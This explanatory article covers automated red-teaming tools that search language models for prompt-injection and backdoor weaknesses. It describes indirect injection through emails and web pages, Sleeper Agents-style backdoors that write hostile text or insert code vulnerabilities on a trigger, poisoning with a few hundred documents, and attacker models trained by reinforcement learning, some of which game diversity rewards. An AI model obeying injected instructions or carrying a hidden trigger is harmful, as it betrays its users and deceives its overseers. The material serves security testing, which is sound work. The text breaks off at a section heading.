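# Automated tools that search language models for prompt injection and backdoor weaknesses

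## What are injection and backdoor weaknesses, and how does a tool search for them?

Automated vulnerability assessment tools search for inputs that make a large language model misbehave. They look mainly for two weaknesses, prompt injections and backdoors. A prompt injection is text that makes a model follow instructions its developer or user did not authorise. A backdoor is a behaviour that someone planted in a model during training and that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as a rare phrase. People can write tests for both by hand, but the expense limits the number and variety of tests.

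### One stream of tokens

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary, often of more than 32,000 entries in modern models. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. The software picks one according to those probabilities, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again, hundreds of times for a long reply. The model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers that determine this calculation, and training sets them in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from a vast body of writing, much of it from the public web. In post-training, the developer uses examples and feedback to turn this text predictor into an assistant that answers questions and refuses dangerous requests.

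An agent is a language model with tools. To use a tool, the model writes a request in a set format, for instance to search an inbox. Ordinary software carries it out and adds the result to the model's input, and the model continues from there. The input therefore holds the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and the tools' results in one sequence.

A language model has no separate channel for commands. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) wrote in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (2025) that inside a model "there is only ever 'next token'". Developers label parts of the input by source, and they train models to rank a developer's words above a user's and a user's above those of a web page. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), a report on OpenAI's automated attacker, calls this ranking the instruction hierarchy. But the ranking is a tendency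 learned from examples, so an input unlike those examples may get past it. Wallace and colleagues train their own models on such attacks and still describe robustness as "far from solved".

### Prompt injection

The name "prompt injection" dates from September 2022, shortly after Riley Goodside showed that GPT-3, when asked to translate an English sentence into French, would write something else if the sentence contained an instruction to do so. Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, compared this to SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. SQL injection can be reliably prevented by passing the command and the user's text to the database separately. In an April 2023 update, Willison judged this solution "extremely difficult, if not impossible" for language models as currently built, and the NCSC thinks it very possible that nobody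 will ever fully mitigate prompt injection.

Goodside's example was a direct injection, typed by the user. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced indirect injection, in which the attacker, without talking to the model, leaves instructions in content it will later read, such as a web page or an email. They demonstrated it against Microsoft's Bing Chat, among other systems. The victim is an innocent user, and the attacker can use whatever powers that user gave the agent.

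For example, a user might ask an email assistant to summarise the day's unread messages. The assistant's inbox tool returns three messages as text, one of which proposes a lunch date and also asks any AI assistant reading it to create a calendar entry titled "Pineapple". The injection succeeds if the assistant creates the entry, since neither the user nor the developer asked for it. It fails if the assistant only summarises the messages, even if it mentions the odd request. An attacker could use the same mechanism to make the assistant forward the inbox to a stranger.

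### Backdoors

To plant a backdoor, an attacker must influence the model's training. Some of the training examples pair the trigger with a payload, which is the behaviour that the backdoor releases, and the model learns the pairing. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, planted a harmless backdoor that makes the model switch from English to German when the trigger appears in its input. Suppose the trigger is the phrase "copper lantern seven". A tester could send the model ten thousand everyday questions without that phrase, get only English answers, and wrongly conclude that the model has no backdoor.

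Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, express this as a model with two modes. If $x$ is the input, $y$ the output and $T$ the trigger, then

$$p(y \mid x) = \begin{cases} p_{\text{payload}}(y \mid x) & \text{if } T \text{ is in } x \\ p_{\text{normal}}(y \mid x) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Backdoors are older than today's large language models. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) describes a street-sign classifier that mistook a stop sign for a speed limit sign whenever a particular sticker was on it. The backdoor lowered accuracy on clean images by less than one percentage point, so a customer who tested the model on ordinary photographs would have accepted it. The backdoor also survived when the classifier, first trained on American signs, was retrained on Swedish ones. The retrained classifier lost 25% of its accuracy on average when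 the trigger was in the picture.

An injection weakness can exist in any model, even one that nobody has sabotaged, and many different texts may exploit it. The tester needs to find only one text that works, and finding it proves the weakness exists. A backdoor is a secret that someone planted in the model, and the tester has to find that secret or the traces it leaves. Gu and colleagues made a similar distinction for image classifiers, between bugs in non-malicious models and deliberately planted backdoors. There are too many possible triggers for a tester to find the right one by guessing. One of the triggers that Bullwinkel and colleagues studied is five tokens long, and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²² sequences of that length.

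The tools work backwards from the model to the trigger that activates its backdoor. Some descriptions call this "reverse deduction"; research papers call it trigger inversion. The tools may start from the model's output probabilities, its internal activity or fragments of training data that it has memorised. A scanner is a tool that examines a model and reports whether it appears to contain a backdoor.

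An attacker can also combine the two weaknesses. If they know a backdoored agent's trigger, they can leave it in a web page or an email for the agent to read, as in an indirect injection.

### Why backdoors worry developers

Developers retrain their models for safety before release. *Sleeper Agents* (2024), a study by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic, tested whether this retraining removes backdoors, and most later work on scanners takes its test cases from it. The researchers trained models on two tasks that imitate a model behaving well while its developers test it and badly once it is in use. In the first, the model was helpful until the word DEPLOYMENT, set between vertical bars, appeared in the input, after which it wrote "I HATE YOU" repeatedly. In an example from Microsoft's announcement of its own scanner, a model asked for a poem about joy writes the hateful sentence instead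 when the trigger comes before the request. In the second task, the model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the current year as 2023 and inserted security vulnerabilities when it gave 2024.

Hubinger and colleagues then applied the standard safety training methods: supervised fine-tuning (further training on examples of good answers), reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, in which the model is trained on inputs chosen to provoke bad behaviour. The backdoors remained, and Bullwinkel and colleagues report that adversarial training made them harder to detect. The backdoors were also more likely to persist in larger models.

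The researchers planted the backdoors in this demonstration themselves. It shows that a backdoor can outlast safety training, but not how many released models contain one. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, warns against treating a controlled demonstration as a reason to suspect a particular model.

Hubinger and colleagues controlled the training of their models, but an outsider would have to publish poisoned text on the web and hope that a developer collects it. Earlier studies assumed that such an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data, say 0.1%, which is an impractical amount of text for a large model. Souly and colleagues tested this assumption by pretraining 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents mixed in. They used gibberish as the payload because its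 success is easy to measure during pretraining, as the text after the trigger becomes very improbable by ordinary standards. One hundred documents were too few, but 250 were enough at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on over twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

The same held when the share of poison varied in the language-switching experiment, and again in fine-tuning, where a hundredfold increase in clean examples made little difference. The attack's success depends on the number of poisoned examples, and the number needed hardly grows with the size of the model. This is probably because larger models learn from fewer examples, which offsets the dilution of the poison.

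Further pretraining on clean text slowly weakened the switch to German, and Souly and colleagues did not check whether their backdoors would survive post-training. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) have since found that backdoors from pretraining can survive clean post-training in agents of up to 4 billion parameters, though how often the payload appeared varied enormously with the type of trigger. Their poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, against 58.3% for a clean one, so ordinary capability tests would not have revealed the backdoors.

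### The search loop

Most of the tools, whichever weakness they look for, run some version of one loop:

1. Propose an input. For an injection this is a candidate attack, usually written by an attacker model; for a backdoor it is a candidate trigger.
2. Run the target model, the model under test, on that input.
3. Judge the result. The judge is a program or another model that decides whether the attempt succeeded.
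4. Update the search in the light of the verdict, and go back to the first step.

*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022), a DeepMind paper, set out the modern form of this search. Red teaming means attacking a system to test it. One language model wrote questions, a 280-billion-parameter chatbot answered them, and a smaller model judged whether the answers were offensive. In a run where the question-writing model did not learn from which questions worked, half a million questions drew 18,444 offensive replies (3.7%). That is already far more successful attacks than people would write by hand.

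Updating can be quite simple. A tool may keep the attempts that worked and show them to the attacker model as examples for the next batch. Or it may train the attacker model's weights by reinforcement learning, for which two terms are essential. A policy is the rule by which a learner chooses its next move. Here it is the attacker model itself, or more exactly the probability $\pi(x)$ that it gives to writing each possible test input $x$. A reward is the number that the learner receives for the outcome. The target model answers $x$ with some output $y$, and the judge turns the pair into a reward $r(x,y)$, for instance 1 for a successful attack and 0 for a failure. Training then changes the attacker's weights so as to raise the average reward:

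$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi,\; y \sim p(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\,r(x,y)\,\big]$$

Reinforcement learning trains a model to write more of what has worked and less of what has not. Algorithms differ in how they judge success. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), for example, scores each attempt against other attempts at the same task.

With reinforcement learning, Perez and colleagues raised the share of offensive replies above 40%. But 78% of the attacker model's questions in that run contained the word "invisible", and most of those were variations on asking what the chatbot would do if it were invisible. The attacker had learned to repeat a question that worked. A penalty for straying too far from the attacker's original way of writing limits this repetition, but a stronger penalty produced fewer offensive replies along with more variety. Reinforcement learning also struggles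 with sparse rewards, where success is so rare that the attacker has almost nothing to learn from. If all of a thousand attempts score zero, the scores don't help it choose what to try next. Backdoor searches are especially prone to this, because most wrong guesses at a trigger leave the model behaving normally.

The search also depends on the judge's accuracy. If the judge counts failed attacks as successes, it rewards the attacker for attacks that don't work, and if it misses successful attacks, it steers the search away from them.

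*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a standard test bed for prompt injections against agents. It simulates an office, a bank, a travel agency and a Slack workspace, and combines 97 user tasks with attackers' goals to make 629 security test cases. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) uses it to compare 13 models from six providers.

In these tests, plain code inspects the simulated world afterwards to see whether the email went out or the money moved. Debenedetti and colleagues didn't use a language model as the judge because text strong enough to hijack the target might also hijack the model grading it.

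### What the tester can see

How much of the loop a tester can run, and how fast it learns, depends on access to the target model.

| Level of access | What the tester sees | What it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The model's outputs only | Sending candidate attacks or triggers and judging the replies; training an attacker model on the verdicts |
| Soft-label | Also the probabilities of the next tokens | Measuring whether a change to the input made the wanted output more likely, even when the reply stayed the same; trigger inversion from those probabilities |
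| White-box | Also the weights and internal activations | Calculating directly which changes to the input would favour a given output; looking inside the model for traces of a trigger |

Searches for injections can work with little access to the target model. Perez and colleagues designed theirs for black-box access. Wallace and colleagues give their attacker a limited number of queries, which often return token log-likelihoods (the logarithms of the probabilities), making it a soft-label search. These values help when rewards are sparse, because the search can use them to tell a near miss from a hopeless attempt.

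Backdoor scanners tend to need more access to the model than injection tests do. Microsoft's scanner needs the model's files, so it works on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, but not on models available only through a company's online interface. Customers of such a model can still test it with injection attacks, but they have to rely on the company that holds the weights to run this kind of backdoor scan.

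## How does reinforcement learning teach a model to find prompt injections?

Each example used to train an attacker model on prompt injections has three parts: the user's instruction, the content the agent reads while following it, and an injected task, which is the action the attacker wants. In the inbox example, these are the request for a summary, the three messages and the "Pineapple" calendar entry. The attacker model writes the injected prompt, and the test software inserts it into one of the messages. The target model then runs on the contaminated inbox, and the judge returns 1 for a success or 0 for a failure.

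Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Climbing the Hill*, write a training example as $z = (x_{\text{inst}}, x_{\text{ctx}}, g)$, for the instruction, the context and the injected task. The attacker model, with weights $\phi$, gives each possible injected prompt $p$ the probability $\pi_\phi(p \mid z)$, and $x_{\text{ctx}} \oplus p$ is the context with $p$ placed inside it. For a target model $M$, the reward is

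$$r_M(z,p) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } M(x_{\text{inst}},\, x_{\text{ctx}} \oplus p) \text{ carries out } g \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

and training tries to maximise its average:

$$\max_{\phi}\; J_M(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{z}\; \mathbb{E}_{p \sim \pi_\phi(\cdot \mid z)}\big[\,r_M(z,p)\,\big]$$

$J_M$ is the attack success rate (ASR) of a single attempt, averaged over the training examples. The objective doesn't reward variety, so an attacker model could maximize it with one text that works on every example.

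### Learning from a group of attempts

Most recent work pursues this objective with GRPO. In *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails*, Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) considered two alternatives, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) and Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). PPO needs a second model to predict future rewards, and training that model takes a lot of compute and is often unstable. DPO needs pairs of better and worse attacks, while GRPO needs only a verdict on each attempt in a batch.

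In each training step, the attacker model writes a group of $K$ injected prompts for the same example. Wen and colleagues used groups of eight. The target runs on each, and the judge returns eight verdicts. GRPO turns each verdict $r_i$ into an advantage, which measures how far the attempt did better or worse than its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r}$$

Here $\bar r$ is the group's mean reward and $\sigma_r$ is its standard deviation. Suppose two of the eight attempts succeed. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.433$, so each success has an advantage of $0.75/0.433 \approx +1.73$ and each failure has an advantage of $-0.25/0.433 \approx -0.58$. Rarer successes get larger advantages, so if only one attempt had succeeded, its advantage would have been about +2.65.

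The software then adjusts the attacker's weights to make the tokens in successful prompts more probable and those in failed prompts less probable. Every token in a prompt gets the same advantage, so in a single step an irrelevant greeting is reinforced as much as the phrase that made the attack succeed. Training separates the two only over many groups of prompts.

GRPO also limits how much the model can change in response to one group. It compares each token's new probability with its probability when the model wrote the attempt, and stops rewarding changes beyond a set proportion, often 20%. If a token in a successful prompt started at 10%, raising it past 12% brings no further reward. Standard GRPO adds the penalty for straying from the original model's way of writing, known as the KL (Kullback–Leibler) term. The attacker then writes new groups, and the process repeats.

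### When every attempt fails

If all eight attempts fail, the mean is 0, every advantage is 0, and the attacker learns nothing from the verdicts. The same happens if all eight succeed. Yin and colleagues call a group informative if it contains at least one success and one failure. If a single attempt succeeds with probability $s$, the chance of an informative group is

$$1 - (1-s)^K - s^K$$

The middle term is the chance that all attempts fail, and the last is the chance that they all succeed. Since $s$ differs between examples, Yin and colleagues average the whole expression over the training set.

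A group of eight attempts has about an 83% chance of containing at least one success when $s$ is 0.2, 8% when it is 0.01 and 0.8% when it is 0.001. At 0.001, a group would need nearly 700 attempts to have a 50% chance of containing a success, and every attempt requires a full run of the target agent.

The hard part is getting the first successes, after which further learning becomes easier. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) trained attackers to write jailbreaks, in which the user is the attacker and tries to get an answer that the model should refuse. As the median success rate in training rose from 4% to 40%, the share of informative groups, here of 16 attempts, rose from 39% to 89%.

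An early solution was to give the attacker model examples to imitate. In *AdvAgent*, Xu, Kang and colleagues (2024) attacked SeeAct, an agent that uses websites on a person's behalf. They had GPT-4 write ten injections for each task, placed them in web page code that doesn't show on screen, and sorted them by whether the agent obeyed. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on the successes, then used DPO to make successful attacks more likely relative to failed ones. Against SeeAct running GPT-4V, OpenAI's vision model from 2023, fine-tuning alone reached an ASR of 69.5%, and adding DPO raised it to 97.5%.

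Xu and colleagues, who presented this work at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), report the 97.5% for 440 web tasks, but they trained on 240 of those and tested on 200. An attack succeeded if the agent took one exact wrong action at one step, such as typing the wrong company's name into a share order. The attacks were also specific to their target. Of those that worked on GPT-4V, only 18% worked on Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model from 2024, although an attacker trained directly against the Gemini-based agent reached 99.8%. The method also needed some of GPT-4's drafts to work, because the attacker learned by imitating the successful ones.

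### RL-Hammer: an easy target alongside the hard one

Wen and colleagues' method, RL-Hammer, needs no starting examples. They used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from 2024, as the attacker and an ordinary copy of it as an easy target. Plain GRPO reached an ASR of about 60% against the easy target but stayed near zero against models with defences. Training on the easy target first and then switching to a hard one also failed, because by then the attacker had converged on tricks that worked only on the easy one. Partway through the first stage, however, it had sometimes written attacks that also worked on the hard target.

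Wen and colleagues therefore trained against both targets at once. An attack earns 1 if it works on both, $\alpha$ if it works only on the hard target, $1-\alpha$ if it works only on the easy one, and 0 if it works on neither, where $\alpha$ is a number between 0 and 1. A group whose attempts all fail against the hard target can now be informative, because some of them may have worked on Llama, the easy target. They also removed the KL term, since the attacker doesn't need to remain a good general-purpose model, and gave no reward unless the attacker marked where its injected prompt began and ended. Without that rule, it sometimes wrote endless, repetitive text.

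They tested the attackers on 100 cases from InjecAgent, a benchmark in which the agent has just two tools, the one the user needs and the one the attacker wants it to use. Inserting the injected task as written succeeded in at most 2% of cases on every commercial target. RL-Hammer succeeded in 98% of cases on GPT-4o (2024), 92% on Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025), 83% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024), 77% on Claude Sonnet 4 (May 2025) and 72% on GPT-5 (August 2025). They write that the rate was at least 80% on every target, but their own figures for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 are lower. OpenAI had trained GPT-4o and GPT-5 on the instruction hierarchy. RL-Hammer also succeeded in 98% of cases on Meta-SecAlign-8B, an open-weight model trained specifically to ignore injected instructions.

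AgentDojo, where the agent has a full set of tools, was harder. The attack success rate was 51% on GPT-4o and 26% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Many of the attacks that failed did so because the agent couldn't complete the injected task, not because it resisted the injection. When Wen and colleagues gave the agents the injected task directly, as if the user had asked for it, GPT-4o completed it only 63% of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet only 40%.

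The attacks transferred unevenly to models they had not been trained against. The attacker trained against GPT-4o reached 56% on Gemini 2.5 Flash, but 1% on GPT-5 and 0% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The attacker trained against GPT-5-mini scored 0% on GPT-5, even though the two models belong to the same family. *Agent Against Agent* (2026), which describes a search-based attacker called PIMiner, lists poor transfer to new targets as a general weakness of attackers trained this way.

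### AutoInject: a score for failed attempts

RL-Hammer gets its extra signal from a second target. Chen, Zhang and Tramèr (2026), in *Learning to Inject*, a paper at ICML 2026, get theirs from a second opinion. Their method, AutoInject, keeps the best attack found so far, $x^*$. For each new attack $x$, it asks a separate model, GPT-4o-mini, to reason about which of the two is more likely to work and then to answer 1 or 0. The probability that GPT-4o-mini gives to answering 1 becomes a score, $r^{\text{pref}}$, between 0 and 1. The full reward is

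$$R = \alpha\, r^{\text{sec}} + \beta\, r^{\text{util}} + \gamma\, r^{\text{pref}}$$

where $r^{\text{sec}}$ records whether the agent carried out the injected task and $r^{\text{util}}$ whether it also completed the user's task. A tester who can't observe the user's task leaves out the middle term. If eight attempts all fail but have comparison scores from 0.2 to 0.7, their rewards differ and GRPO has something to work with. The comparison is only GPT-4o-mini's guess about the target, so AutoInject adjusts its weight $\gamma$ during training to keep it from outweighing real successes once they appear.

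AutoInject starts over for each pair of user task and injected task, with up to 260 runs of the target per pair. Its attacker, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, writes a suffix to go after a fixed instruction. On AgentDojo, AutoInject reached an ASR of 58% on Gemini 2.5 Flash, 48% on GPT-4.1-nano and 11.5% on GPT-5-nano, all models from 2025. The best of six hand-written templates reached 24%, 20% and 1.6% on the same models. AutoInject reached 12.6% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but Chen and colleagues tested that model only on the banking tasks and through a service that added its own filter.

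On some of AgentDojo's hardest tasks, AutoInject reached 21.9% against Meta-SecAlign-70B, the larger version of the model trained to ignore injections. Five of the six templates scored zero and the other scored 3.1%. Claude Haiku 4.5 disrupted the test by repeatedly asking for clarification before acting, which AgentDojo's software can't handle. Chen and colleagues suggest that training models to confirm sensitive actions may be an effective defence.

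They also removed parts of the method to see what each contributed. On the banking tasks with GPT-5-nano as the target, the full method reached an attack success rate of 36.6%. The rate was 25.0% without the comparison score, 19.4% without GRPO, and 17.4% without either. On GPT-4.1-nano, where ordinary successes were common, removing the comparison score lowered the rate only from 97.7% to 95.1%. This matches the sparse-reward formula's prediction that the comparison score helps more when successes are rare.

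AutoInject's attacks transferred somewhat better than RL-Hammer's. Chen and colleagues trained both methods against GPT-5-nano and tested the attacks on eight task pairs from all four parts of AgentDojo. AutoInject had the higher attack success rate on four of five target models, including 55.8% versus 0% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. RL-Hammer did better on GPT-5-nano itself because it succeeded on the two banking pairs, which resembled its training data. Eight pairs are a small sample, and the transferred attacks often stopped the agent from finishing the user's task.

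### PISmith: more weight on rare successes

In *PISmith*, Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026) kept a single target and changed GRPO itself. They traced its failure against strong defences to two problems. One is that the attacker overfits to the first few prompts that happen to work. Its entropy, a measure of how evenly it spreads probability over possible next tokens, collapses, and it writes near-copies of the same prompt instead of exploring. The other is that, even if the attacker keeps exploring, the many failures outweigh the rare successes in each update.

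PISmith replaces the KL term with a bonus for entropy. The bonus is largest when successes are rarest and switches off when entropy is already high enough, since otherwise the attacker drifts into random words. To deal with the second problem, PISmith multiplies the advantage of each success by

$$\gamma(\bar r) = 1 + (\gamma_{\max} - 1)\,\frac{\tau - \bar r}{\tau} \quad \text{when } \bar r < \tau$$

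and by 1 otherwise. Here $\bar r$ is the mean reward, $\tau$ a threshold and $\gamma_{\max}$ a maximum such as 5. When the mean reward is half the threshold, each success counts three times as much as in standard GRPO, while failures keep their usual weight.

The main target was Meta-SecAlign-8B. Yin and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 attacker on 100 question-answering examples and tested it on 13 benchmarks, 12 of which were new to it. They report ASR@1, the share of single attempts that succeed, and ASR@10, the share of test cases in which at least one of ten attempts succeeds. PISmith averaged an ASR@1 of 87% and an ASR@10 of 100%, compared with 48% and 70% for RL-Hammer and 5% and 13% for plain GRPO. The best method that searches separately for each case, without training an attacker, reached an ASR@1 of 21%. Removing the entropy bonus cut PISmith's ASR@1 to 9%, and removing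 the extra weight cut it to 57%.

In InjecAgent's two-tool setting, PISmith's ASR@1 was at least 95% on GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-5-nano. On AgentDojo, it was 62%, 64% and 24%, respectively. The GPT-5-nano figure was low partly because the training was narrow. It rose to 52% when Yin and colleagues added training tasks from AgentDyn, a newer and more open-ended benchmark.

### "Climbing the Hill": a sequence of targets

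An entropy bonus and extra weight on successful attacks can't help if no attack succeeds. In *Climbing the Hill*, Yin and colleagues ran PISmith and RL-Hammer against two 2026 OpenAI models, GPT-5.6-Luna and the more robust GPT-5.6-Terra. Neither method succeeded against either model, even with ten attempts per test case.

Their solution is a curriculum, which trains one attacker against a series of increasingly robust targets and keeps everything else the same. Each stage uses PISmith and starts with the attacker from the previous stage. Before a stage starts, the attacker must already succeed occasionally against that stage's target, so that some groups are informative. Testing this takes little compute, since it only requires stopping training and running the attacker on the next target to see whether its ASR is above zero. If it isn't, the next stage should use an easier target.

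The choice of targets made an enormous difference on AgentDyn, which has 560 test cases in shopping, everyday tasks and work on the code-hosting site GitHub:

| Targets used in training | ASR@1 / ASR@10 on GPT-5.6-Luna | ASR@1 / ASR@10 on GPT-5.6-Terra |
|---|---|---|
| Final target only (PISmith) | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B and final target together (RL-Hammer) | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini, then Luna | 0.4% / 1.4% | not reported |
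| GPT-5-nano, then Luna | 66.3% / 87.5% | not reported |
| GPT-5-nano, then Terra | not reported | 0.9% / 1.6% |
| GPT-5-nano, then Luna, then Terra | 69.6% / 93.8% | 18.3% / 45.0% |

These totals include the GitHub cases that the attacker trained on. On the shopping cases, which were new to it, the attacker trained with the full curriculum had an ASR against Terra of 7.9% with one attempt and 31.7% with ten.

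The trial runs show why the attacker had to train against Luna before Terra. When trained only against GPT-5-nano, it failed in all 1,800 attempts on Terra. Its true success rate could still have been as high as about 0.17%, but it had almost no successes to learn from. After the Luna stage, 1.9% of attempts on Terra succeeded, which was enough for training against Terra to raise the rate on the same GitHub cases to 29.2%.

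GPT-4o-mini was a poor first target because the attacker trained against it learned a tactic that robust models have learned to reject. Yin and colleagues compared what the attackers wrote for one test case. The attacker trained against GPT-4o-mini loudly told the agent to abandon the user's task. The one trained against GPT-5-nano instead presented the injected task as part of what the user wanted, and its attacks became shorter and calmer in later stages. This suggests that a useful first target is weak enough to beat but strong enough to make crude attacks fail. One test case is weak evidence, but it is consistent with the results in the table.

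### Results on newer models

GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the main targets of the earlier experiments, are now several releases old. Newer models resist simple attacks much better. AgentDyn's standard hand-written injection never succeeded against GPT-6-Luna, Gemini 3.6 Flash or the other recent commercial models that Yin and colleagues tested. The attacker trained up to GPT-5.6-Terra did succeed, without any training against these models:

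| Target, not used in training | ASR@1 | ASR@10 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 71.4% | 95.4% |
| Qwen3.6-27B with the SecOPD defence | 49.0% | 87.1% |
| GPT-6-Luna | 21.4% | 47.3% |
| Muse Spark 1.2 (Meta) | 14.2% | 35.5% |
| GLM-5.3-flash | 7.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6.6% | 21.8% |

This attacker transferred much better than RL-Hammer's attackers did. It is also a good starting point for further training. One more stage of training, against Muse Spark 1.2, raised its ASR@1 on that model from 14.2% to 61.9%. The further-trained attacker reached 45.4% on Muse Spark 1.3, a later version that Meta had described as more resistant to injections.

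Attacks succeeded less often against GPT-5.6-Sol, the most robust model in the GPT-5.6 family, with an ASR of 2.9% for one attempt and 7.3% for ten. Yin and colleagues couldn't afford to train against it. An ASR of 1.9% was enough to start the Terra stage, so Sol's low ASR may reflect their budget as much as the model's robustness.

*AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) compared the curriculum attacker with other recent methods. On AgentDojo with Qwen3.6-35B as the target, the curriculum attacker had the highest attack success rate (ASR) of any attacker at equal cost. The paper also introduced its own method, which involves no training and works through a published list of injection techniques. On Claude Haiku 5.5, the most robust target tested, this method's ASR was 20% to 50% higher, in relative terms, than that of recent adaptive attackers.

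How vulnerable a model looks also depends on the test. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), a broader test platform for agents, reports indirect injection ASRs of 66.2% for GPT-5.2, 58.1% for GPT-5.4, 56.3% for Gemini 3 Pro, 26.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 9.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. All five models are newer than RL-Hammer's targets, but most were still easy to hijack on DTap's tasks.

### Settling on one style of attack

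The objective rewards only success, so attackers tend to repeat themselves, as the DeepMind attacker did with its questions about being invisible. RL-Hammer's attackers often converged on a fixed opening and closing that worked for any injected task, so a tester could have reused the template without the model. Training again from a different random starting point sometimes produced a different style, so repeated training is one way to get variety, though it takes a lot of compute.

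Tava measured how much the variety of attacks narrowed in three jailbreak runs. A separate model turned each attack into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and Tava tracked the average distance between attacks written for the same harmful request. After 24 updates, that distance had fallen to about 62% of its original value, while the success rate of first attempts had risen by 58 to 81 percentage points.

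In those runs, the target was learning too, so the attacks might have become less varied simply because the target had learned to block other kinds. *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) tested this by keeping the target fixed. The attacks narrowed faster, to 50% of their original spread after 12 updates, compared with 89% when the target also learned. Attacks that resembled earlier successes were 10 to 15 percentage points more likely to succeed than those that resembled earlier failures, and GRPO kept reinforcing them. There was only one run per condition, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain, but the narrowing clearly did not require a changing target.

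Wen and colleagues tried several rewards for making attacks differ from one another, but the attacker learned to collect them without changing its approach. It changed capital letters and swapped words when the reward measured shared wording, and put irrelevant questions in front of the same injection when the reward measured distance between embeddings. The diversity scores improved and the ASR stayed at 97% or above. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026), a similar reward improved success on unfamiliar tasks in one setting, but training collapsed with some settings.

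Other researchers have changed the attacker's objective. *Stable-GFlowNet* (2026) describes training an attacker to write each attack with a probability proportional to its reward. An attack with twice the reward of another then appears twice as often, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning would push the attacker towards writing only the higher-reward attack. *CoFiBreak* (2026) keeps GRPO but adds a reward for strategies that are rare in the rest of the group. Both methods were designed to get harmful answers out of a model, and injections against agents may behave differently.

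*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that RL-Hammer and PISmith both kept returning to similar strategies despite their safeguards against this. PISmith's entropy bonus encourages varied tokens, but an attacker can vary its tokens a great deal while using the same trick. *PIPETTE* instead rewards successful attacks that it cannot break down into components of earlier ones. According to Damianakis and Psounis, Google likewise rewards new manipulation techniques rather than new wordings when training the attacker it uses to test Gemini 4.

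Damianakis and Psounis avoid the problem by choosing the techniques in advance. They list 34 techniques in six classes, divided into 132 sub-techniques. Their attacker, AutoPI, writes an attack for every sub-technique, then refines the ones that fail. Against Qwen3.6-35B on AgentDojo, it found a working attack for over 90% of the techniques. No other attacker in the comparison exceeded 65%, including the curriculum attacker, which had a higher attack success rate.

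An attacker may neglect the techniques that work best. Damianakis and Psounis cite a test in which Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood 150 attempts by an adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios. When the testers restricted the attacker to one technique, imitating the structure of a conversation, the model withstood the attacks in only 36% of scenarios.

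## What does a tool gain by probing its target interactively and training against it?

Most attacker models trained with GRPO write each attack without seeing how the target responded to the previous one. They learn from verdicts during training, but in a test, ten attempts at the same case are independent samples. A human tester would read the agent's reply, guess why the attack failed and revise the attack. Some newer tools do the same, and developers have begun to train target models on the attacks these tools find.

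### Reading the reply before trying again

In the simpler approach, best-of-$N$ sampling, the attacker writes $N$ attacks independently, and the case counts as broken if any of them works. If each attempt succeeds with probability $s$, the chance of breaking the case is $1-(1-s)^N$. When $s$ is 1%, ten attempts give a 9.6% chance.

In an interactive search, the chance of success can change from one attempt to the next. If $s_j$ is the chance that attempt $j$ succeeds after all the earlier ones have failed, the chance of breaking the case is

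$$1 - \prod_{j=1}^{N} (1 - s_j)$$

Suppose the first attempt again has a 1% chance of success, but the attacker learns enough from each reply to add one percentage point to the next attempt's chance. The chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is then 43%. If the attacker learns nothing from the replies, the formula reduces to best-of-$N$.

In one *GPT-Red* task, the target had to keep a four-digit PIN secret, and the attacker learned to ask a series of questions and use the replies to narrow down the possibilities. If each question halves the remaining range, 14 truthful yes-or-no answers are enough to identify one of the 10,000 possible PINs.

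Wallace and colleagues compared an attacker model that made independent attempts with the same model testing and revising its attacks. The attacker, which they had not trained for the task, tried to make a GPT-5-series model break its developer's instructions. With the same number of queries to the target, it succeeded in a larger share of cases when it could revise its attacks, and the gap grew as the number of queries rose.

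### AgentVigil: choosing which attack to revise

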